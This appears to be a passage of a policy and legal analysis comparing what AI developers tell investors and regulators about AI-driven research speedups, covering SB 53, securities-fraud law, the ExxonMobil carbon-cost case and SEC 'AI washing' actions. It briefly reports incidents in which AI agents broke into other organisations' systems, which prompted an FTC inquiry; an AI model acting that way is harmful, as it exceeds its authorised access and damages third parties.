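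Publication worked better in the 2009 stress tests, when the Federal Reserve estimated how 19 large banks would cope with a deeper recession and released each bank's results. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) found that investors had largely worked out which banks would need more capital before the results came out, but learned something from how much each one needed. American banks have since had both confidential ratings and public test results, rather like the combined channel in Goltsman and Pavlov's model.

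The comparison with banks makes AI oversight look stronger than it is in two ways. Bank examiners have legal powers, and banks can't choose their examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. Banks also follow common accounting rules, while AI developers have no agreed method of measuring a speedup, so an official may learn little even from a figure reported honestly in private. The reasons for secrecy also differ. Supervisors keep bank ratings private partly to avoid runs, but an AI developer has no depositors and worries mainly about rivals.

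### Who wants the figures published?

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presented an expanded version in July 2025 as a public disclosure law. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* called it a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. John Bailey makes the conservative case for mandated transparency in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers it the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Another argument for making speedup claims public is that a firm would find it harder to slant a figure for one audience when investors, rivals and staff can all read it.

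In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that publishing companies' practices lets independent experts criticise them, but argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". That objection applies even more strongly to a confidential summary, which independent experts can't criticise.

Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. It also reports that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and evidence of risk. California's legislators had a different reason for confidentiality, finding that publishing internal-use assessments could threaten public safety. Both arguments are strong for a description of how to automate research, but much weaker for a single figure for the pace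 of research, which gives a rival little to copy.

Confidential reporting also depends on officials who can judge what they receive, and California started with little capacity to do this. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the emergency office had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, supports SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own safeguards while the government checks their claims, but concludes that California needs better means of evaluation and a response to AI that fully automates its own research. One of the report's authors has since joined the emergency office, and another has joined Anthropic.

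California may soon go further. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state proposed safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. A modest change to SB 53 would help with research acceleration. The state could require each quarterly summary to include the developer's estimate of its own research pace, calculated the same way every time, and let the emergency office say publicly when that estimate contradicts what the company has told everyone else.

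## What legal risk comes from telling investors and regulators different things?

A developer that gives investors one speedup figure and a regulator another leaves written evidence of both. US courts let plaintiffs quote a company's own statements against it, so an investor could use what the company told the regulator, and a prosecutor could use its S-1 filing. Either document may help show that the other was false or incomplete, or that the company knew so at the time. But both can be true if they describe different things.

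### A threefold speedup that the regulator never heard about

Suppose a developer states in its S-1 that AI has made its research three times as fast, and sells 100 million shares at $80 each. In the same month, it tells a regulator in confidence that AI has caused "no material acceleration" of its research. Six months later, a former employee reveals the confidential report, and the shares fall to $60.

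If both statements are about the same thing, at least one is false. Which one depends on the true research speedup:

| True research speedup | "Three times as fast" | "No material acceleration" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | True |
| 1.6 | False | Probably false |
| 3 | True | False |

A developer that tells investors AI has made its work three times as fast, and tells a regulator AI has made little or no difference, is in most trouble if the true speedup is 1.6 times. Investors can then show that it exaggerated, and the regulator can show that it played the speedup down. If the true speedup is threefold or there is none, only one of them has a case. The developer still can't choose its defence freely, because convincing a court that the speedup was threefold would give the regulator the proof it needs.

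Each opponent would have to prove something different:

| Who brings the case | Law | What they must prove | What they need not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who bought shares from the offering | Section 11 of the Securities Act | The S-1 was materially false or misleading when it took effect | Intent and, usually, that they relied on the statement |
| Investors who bought at other times or in private sales | Rule 10b-5 | A material falsehood or half-truth, intent or recklessness, reliance, and a loss that it caused | – |
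| The SEC | Rule 10b-5 | A material falsehood or half-truth in connection with a sale, and intent or recklessness | Reliance or loss |
| Federal prosecutors | The federal false-statements law | The company knowingly and wilfully told a federal agency something materially false | That the agency believed it |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's own safety framework | Reliance or loss |

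Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's main rule against securities fraud. Nisli (2026), in *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?*, points out that it applies to private companies as well as public ones, so a false speedup figure in a pitch for a funding round can violate it. Once a company's shares trade on an efficient market, investors who sue usually don't have to show they read the false statement, because courts presume the share price reflected it. Anthropic's essays and system cards therefore carry more legal risk now that the company has sold shares to the public.

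The confidential report would help investors most in proving intent, since it shows that someone at the developer held a different view. But if the safety team wrote the report and the finance team wrote the S-1, investors would want evidence, such as an email or a meeting, that the same executive saw both. Anthropic would find it harder to argue that no one person knew of both views, because its chief executive has to sign the S-1 and also makes the final decision on whether the company has crossed its research threshold.

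Investors would also have to get hold of the report, which the SEC can subpoena. Under a 1995 law, investors must set out specific facts that strongly suggest fraud before they can demand a company's documents, so they depend on leaks, whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

Under Section 11, the company is liable even if everyone involved was honest, though directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated the S-1 with reasonable care. In the example, buyers who still held their shares would have lost $20 a share, or $2 billion in total. If the developer proved that $15 of the fall came from a general slump in AI shares, it would owe only $500 million.

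Under Rule 10b-5, investors would have to prove how much of the fall in the share price the false statement caused. This can be hard because several pieces of news about an AI company often come out together, as when Anthropic's first amendment combined new wording on safety with a quarterly loss. If nobody can separate the effects, investors tend to lose under Rule 10b-5, but the company tends to pay under Section 11.

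### Can different definitions save the developer?

The developer's best defence is that it was measuring two different things. Suppose its researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI makes that part three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole goes only 1.25 times as fast. If the regulator's form defines a material acceleration as a doubling, the developer can truthfully tell the regulator that there was none and tell investors that its researchers write code three times as fast.

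In the example, though, the S-1 claimed that research was three times as fast. Courts ask what a reasonable reader would have understood, so a definition the developer kept in its own files doesn't help much. Internal messages that used "3x" for both purposes would make the defence look invented.

Another difficulty is that "material" means different things for different audiences. A fact is material to investors if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It is material to a federal agency if it could influence the agency's decision. A small difference close to a threshold, as in Anthropic's August risk report, may therefore be material to an agency but not to investors.

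The developer might also present its figure as an opinion, such as "We estimate that AI has tripled the speed of our research." In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that readers would expect to hear. If the company recently reported the opposite conclusion to a regulator, that report looks very much like such a fact.

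### What happened when ExxonMobil used two carbon costs

The closest precedent comes from the oil industry. ExxonMobil told the public that it planned for future climate policy by assuming a "proxy cost" of carbon, which would reach about $60 a ton in developed countries by 2030 and $80 by 2040. To assess particular projects, its planners used a separate, generally lower estimate of greenhouse gas costs. For oil sands projects in Alberta, they used the province's actual rules, which taxed only part of a project's emissions.

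New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil, arguing that investors thought the company applied the public figure to its projects. The state had an advantage over most plaintiffs because the New York laws it used do not require proof of intent or reliance, but it lost after a twelve-day trial. In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, Judge Ostrager (2019) found that the two costs were different measures with different purposes, and that ExxonMobil's publications had described them separately.

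He also found that the difference was not material. The figures were guesses about costs decades away and did not affect the company's accounts. The state called no investor who claimed to have been misled, and the only analyst it called had read the two main reports a year late and learned nothing new from them. The share price did not rise after ExxonMobil published them. When the state's expert replaced the internal costs with the public ones in 27 of the company's models, the projects still showed an average return of 12.7%.

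The state also suggested that ExxonMobil was correcting a mistake when it partly aligned the two sets of figures ten weeks after publishing the reports. The company showed that it had been considering the change for at least four years. A developer that revises its definition of a speedup could face the same suspicion, and its best defense would be dated records of its discussions about the change.

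The ruling on materiality is open to criticism because shareholders make decisions other than whether to buy or sell. ExxonMobil had published the reports in return for shareholders withdrawing two proposals, so the information had affected what some shareholders did. But one of those shareholders, testifying for the state, said the company had acted in good faith.

Investors got further in federal court, at least at first. In 2018 a judge in Texas let their case go ahead because they alleged that ExxonMobil's public carbon cost was higher than its internal one (Law360, 2018). In 2023 the same court refused to let them sue as a group over those statements (Climate Litigation Database, *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corp*). Paul, Weiss (2026), the law firm that defended ExxonMobil, says the judge found that the statements had no effect on the share price. A jury cleared the company of the remaining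 claims in May 2026 (Brewer, 2026, *Texas Jury Clears Exxon Of 10-Year Securities Class Action*), and in September the judge refused a new trial (Brewer, *Court Lets Stand Exxon Win In Decade-Old Securities Case*).

So a gap between two figures was enough to start a long lawsuit but not to win it. A speedup claim like the one in the example would be easier to attack because it describes the present instead of 2040, the S-1 mentions only one measure, and analysts do pay attention to such figures, as PitchBook did with Anthropic's figures on code.

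A company may also have to reveal secrets in a case it wins. ExxonMobil produced millions of pages of documents, and the trial made scores of its internal models and memoranda public. An AI developer in the same position might have to show rivals the methods it had redacted from its reports.

### Forecasts, and risks that have already happened

US law gives companies a safe harbour for forecasts. Investors generally can't sue over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings. The safe harbour never protects statements about what AI has already done. It also excludes initial public offerings, so it didn't protect Anthropic's S-1, whose cover says the offering is an initial one. A developer that predicts in its first S-1 that AI will double the company's pace by 2028 can still argue that its warnings made the prediction reasonable to publish,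 but only under rules about cautionary language that judges developed themselves.

A warning that something "could" happen may also mislead readers if it has already happened. The federal appeals court for the western states held this in *In re Alphabet* (2021), where Google's parent company had repeated its general warnings about security problems in its reports after discovering that a flaw had exposed users' data. The court applied the same rule in *In re Facebook* (2023) to the misuse of data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, even though the harm to Facebook's business had yet to appear. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Facebook decision, but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling.

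Other courts are more lenient. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the appeals court in Cincinnati reasoned that readers expect risk warnings to describe the future, not the present. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, where the stricter rule applies.

Anthropic's second filing admitted that the company had already failed to notice an acceleration, a step toward the disclosure that the *Alphabet* ruling encourages. Anthropic also replaced the earlier wording before the S-1 took effect, which matters because Section 11 liability is judged on the text as of that date.

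Other warnings in the filing remain conditional. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". If Anthropic already had a model it could not properly evaluate, investors could use that warning against the company, but nothing in the public record shows that it had one.

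### What a false report to a regulator costs

The penalties for misleading officials vary enormously:

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US false-statements law | Knowingly and wilfully misleading a federal agency | Five years in prison, plus fines |
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, compliance with their own framework | $1 million per violation |
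| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | False statements and missing reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission, even through carelessness | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

TV3's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą* reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, about every eight minutes, so such a fine would hardly affect it. A maximum fine from the European Commission would affect it, because 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion.

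SB 53 also exempts a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The developer in the example might have a second defense, because denying any acceleration breaks the law only if the denial concerns catastrophic risk or the company's framework. The federal false-statements law is the more serious threat to individuals, but it generally doesn't apply to reports that go only to a state office.

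SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million does little by itself to deter a large developer from lying in a private report to regulators. The larger deterrent is that investors might obtain the report and use it in a suit worth billions. SB 53 exempts the report from public records requests, but that alone would not stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy.

### What the SEC has punished so far

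The SEC's cases over exaggerated AI claims, often called "AI washing", have mostly involved small companies and quite blatant falsehoods. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) covers the first two cases, which were against investment advisers. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes those brought in August and September 2026. The table's third column gives the authorities' account, which those who settled did not necessarily admit.

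| Company and year | What it claimed | What the authorities say was true | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built this | Settled for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It could not support the claim | Settled for $175,000 |
| Presto, 2025 | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to help with most orders, and another company owned the AI it first used | Settled without a fine |
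| Nate, 2025 | AI completed 93% to 97% of purchases on its shopping app | Contract workers handled the vast majority | Civil and criminal charges against the founder |
| GenesisAI, 2026 | It had revenue, a high valuation and a waiting list for its marketplace for AI models | The marketplace was never viable, and the list did not exist | Settled |
| Cryptoaiml, 2026 | Its AI trading signals were 98% accurate | It made no trades | Pending |
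| TSAI Pro, 2026 | Customers could earn guaranteed profits by renting its AI trading bots | The bots did not exist | Pending |

*SEC, AI Startup Settle Action Over $5.3M Offering* (Perera, 2026) reports that GenesisAI and its founder raised more than $5.3 million and agreed to pay just over $100,000 in a settlement with the SEC. Prison is possible when the AI claims are a cover for theft. In February 2026, a court sentenced Ramil Palafox to 20 years for a $198 million scheme built around an AI trading platform that never existed, Nisli reports.

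None of these companies exaggerated how much AI sped up its own research. Nate's case is the closest because its claim was about the share of work that AI did. Its founder allegedly told employees to hide the human labour and had engineers process orders by hand during demonstrations for investors. A developer that secretly had people finish tasks it credited to AI would be doing much the same. Choosing a generous definition of a task that AI "leads" is different, particularly if the developer publishes the definition.

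Private investors are also suing more often. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) reports that class actions over AI claims more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. In one, investors accuse the medical company Tempus of overstating its AI capabilities and the value of its contracts.

The SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, said on 30 October 2026 that the agency was watching AI companies' disclosures. Gesmer Updegrove expects future cases to concern the financing of AI more than its capabilities. But National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) advises companies to check their claims about productivity gains against data, which would include most speedup claims by developers.

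### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without proving that a company meant to deceive. It has often pursued AI claims made to businesses as well as to consumers, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026). A speedup figure in a sales pitch for a coding tool could therefore lead to FTC action, even if no investor saw it.

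The FTC opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers and followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. It also covers METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse such incidents.

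On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its S-1, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November.

The FTC's demands cover marketing materials as well as safety incidents and safeguards, so its lawyers will be able to compare what each company told customers with what it wrote internally. Nothing public suggests that the FTC is investigating speedup claims. A false answer to the FTC would also fall under the federal false-statements law.

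California's attorney general went further in November and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that its culture puts rapid growth and model development ahead of safety (Sostav, *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*). A company that boasts to investors about the speed of its research gives lawyers useful quotations for such a case, even if every figure is accurate.

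### Does the risk produce consistency, vagueness or silence?

In a hypothetical example, a precise speedup figure would add $100 million to what a developer raises, while the phrase "significantly faster" would add $30 million. Losing a lawsuit would cost $1 billion.

| What the developer does | Gain from investors | Chance of losing a lawsuit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives investors a precise figure and the regulator a different one | $100 million | 20% | −$100 million |
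| Gives both the same precise figure | $100 million | 5% | $50 million, less the cost of any new rule |
| Tells both "significantly faster" | $30 million | 1% | $20 million |
| Says nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The developer does best to be consistent unless the regulator's response would cost it more than $30 million, in which case it does better to be vague. Legal risk therefore discourages contradictions but doesn't necessarily give readers more information.

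The ExxonMobil ruling gives companies more reason to be vague. Ostrager held that generalizations about a company's business practices can't be material misrepresentations, and ExxonMobil benefited from having described its project costs only as a concept, without numbers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a similarly vague statement from the S-1, that Anthropic's models "increasingly perform our research". A plaintiff would struggle to prove that wrong. But Anthropic has published precise figures elsewhere, with definitions and caveats that would help it in court.

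A private company between funding rounds takes the least legal risk by saying nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a company doesn't make a misleading statement under Rule 10b-5 by staying silent on a subject, although half-truths can still violate the rule. Silence is riskier in an S-1, the registration filing for a public offering, because Section 11 also creates liability for omitting facts that SEC rules require, such as the company's most significant risks. A developer that depends on AI to speed up its research, and fears losing control of it, could hardly leave the subject out.

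A regulator could make it easier for developers to stay consistent by prescribing how to calculate a speedup. A developer could then give investors and the regulator the same number and cite the official method, and neither could accuse it of choosing a definition to suit the other. Without such a method, its lawyers have good reason to prefer describing the speedup in words to giving a number.
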